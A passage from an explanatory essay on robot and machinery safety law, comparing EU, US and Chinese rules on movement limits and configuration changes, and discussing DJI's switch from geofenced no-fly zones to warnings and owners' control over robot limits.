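The critics are partly right. Until the Commission acts, no machinery rule will match the AI Act's requirements on training data. But the AI Act's rules for AI in other products will not apply before August 2028 either, because the Omnibus postponed them by a year. Machinery is still at a disadvantage because its rules have yet to be written. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, also points out that the existing safety requirements still apply in full. From January 2027, those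 requirements would make a new forklift record its safety decisions if its AI counts as self-evolving. If a frozen network does not count as self-evolving, the critics' example still holds.

The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. An AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only for user assistance or convenience. Emergency braking should still qualify, though a manufacturer that marketed it as driver assistance could try to argue otherwise.

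### The United States and China

The United States has no general machinery law like the EU's. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA enforces this duty, along with rules on machine guards and on disconnecting power during maintenance, but has no standard specifically for robots. The detailed requirements are in a voluntary standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, which is the American version of ISO 10218. OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard, and customers can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

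If the integrator's change injured an American worker, OSHA would normally look first at the employer. Workers' compensation laws usually prevent employees from suing their employer for negligence, so the worker might sue the robot's maker or the integrator. In New York, the changed setting could protect the maker. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a design defect after such a substantial alteration. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder without its guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn of the dangers of foreseeable alterations. A robot maker that knows its customers raise speed limits could have such a duty.

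China's Civil Code makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products. China also has many standards. Those marked GB are compulsory, while those marked GB/T are recommendations unless a law or contract makes them binding. Standards for humanoids are being developed, but an amusement-park manager interviewed after the Xiangyang accident said that his industry had no common standard for shows.

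China also has a digital identity scheme that covers more than 28,000 robots. An identity number can help an investigator trace a robot to its maker and owner, which would be useful after an accident involving a maker, an exhibition company and a museum. The number does not restrict the robot's movements, and it would help explain a kick only if its record included the configuration loaded that day and any earlier changes.

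| | Movement limits | Changes to the configuration | Where the rules are silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from January 2027 | The manufacturer sets them in its risk assessment | The machine must prevent dangerous changes and collect evidence of any change | Permitted forces and speeds, the content of the change record, the meaning of "self-evolving" |
| United States | Employers must control recognised hazards, with figures in voluntary standards | No general federal duty to lock or log a robot's settings | Outside certification of learned safety components in ordinary robots |
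| China | Mostly a matter for standards, many of them voluntary | The identity scheme helps trace a robot | An identity number alone does not fix or record a speed limit |

### DJI's decision to replace no-fly zones with warnings

A manufacturer can also remove a limit deliberately. For years, the Chinese drone maker DJI used geofencing, software that compares a drone's position with a map and stops it from taking off in or entering certain areas, such as around airports. Pilots with permission to fly in these areas could ask DJI to unlock them. On 13 January 2025, DJI announced that in the United States it would replace these zones with warnings based on Federal Aviation Administration maps. Pilots could then dismiss a warning and keep flying.

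DJI argued that the operator is ultimately responsible for a flight and that the FAA does not require geofencing. It added that the authorities could now also use Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position. The old system had also delayed legitimate flights, including those of emergency services waiting for an unlock. DJI had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier and said it had seen no evidence of increased risk there.

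Brendan Schulman, who had led DJI's policy work, criticised the decision. He argued that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and that the change could have a very large effect on pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. The timing also drew attention because, four days before the announcement, a small drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The change can't have caused that collision, which happened despite the safeguards in place at the time.

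DJI's arguments are stronger for trained pilots, who have other ways to check the airspace and sometimes have urgent reasons to enter it, than for beginners who dismiss a warning. Remote ID can help the police find a pilot, but it doesn't keep the drone away from an aircraft. DJI's year in Europe without an observed increase is relevant but limited evidence about collisions, which are rare anyway. Letting emergency services lift the block instantly would have met their complaint without removing the limit for everyone else.

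The Machinery Regulation would make such a decision harder to defend for a robot on the ground. The manufacturer has to remove hazards through design where it can, then add protective measures, and use warnings only for the risks that remain. The regulation is less clear about updates. It defines a substantial modification as one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so a manufacturer could argue that its own update doesn't count because it was planned. Under the recitals, the manufacturer should assess future updates that it foresees when the machine goes on sale, but it may not think of an update that removes a limit until later. Authorities can still act against a machine that presents a risk, but perhaps only after thousands of robots have installed the update.

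### Useful updates and the owner's control

The EU rules forbid only changes that could create a hazard, so fixed limits prevent fewer useful updates than some developers claim. A maker can replace the learned controller as often as it likes if the safety functions still hold the robot within its limits. It can also plan for several speeds from the start, such as 0.58 metres per second near people and 1.5 behind a closed fence.

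The objection is stronger when the update improves a learned safety component, because a notified body may have to examine the change first. As an invented example, suppose a fleet of robots encounters people a million times a month and fails to notice them once in 10,000 encounters, and an update is expected to halve that rate. If the update works and approval takes six months, the delay causes 300 additional failures. But if the update instead fails once in 1,000 encounters, releasing it unchecked adds 900 failures in the first month, or nine if it is tried on only 1 per cent of the fleet. Regulators could therefore reasonably allow quick, limited trials of safety improvements while conventional limits stay in force, though this argument does not support raising a speed limit without assessment.

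Others argue that people should control the machines they own. A manufacturer can use locked settings to prevent independent repairs or to charge extra for a faster robot. If the manufacturer goes out of business, nobody may be able to unlock them. A disabled owner may need a robot to lift more than the standard setting allows. Under EU law, private owners who modify a machine for their own use do not take on the manufacturer's duties, but manufacturers must prevent operators from making dangerous changes. An owner may therefore be allowed to remove a limit even though the law required the manufacturer to make that difficult.

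Owners have a strong case for controlling a robot's limits when only they are at risk. But visitors, children and neighbours have not agreed to a faster robot, just as airline passengers have no say in whether a drone pilot dismisses a warning. A reasonable compromise would let owners freely repair the robot, choose its software and change its tasks, but raising a force or speed limit would require a physical key and a new test, and would leave a record that an injured visitor could obtain.
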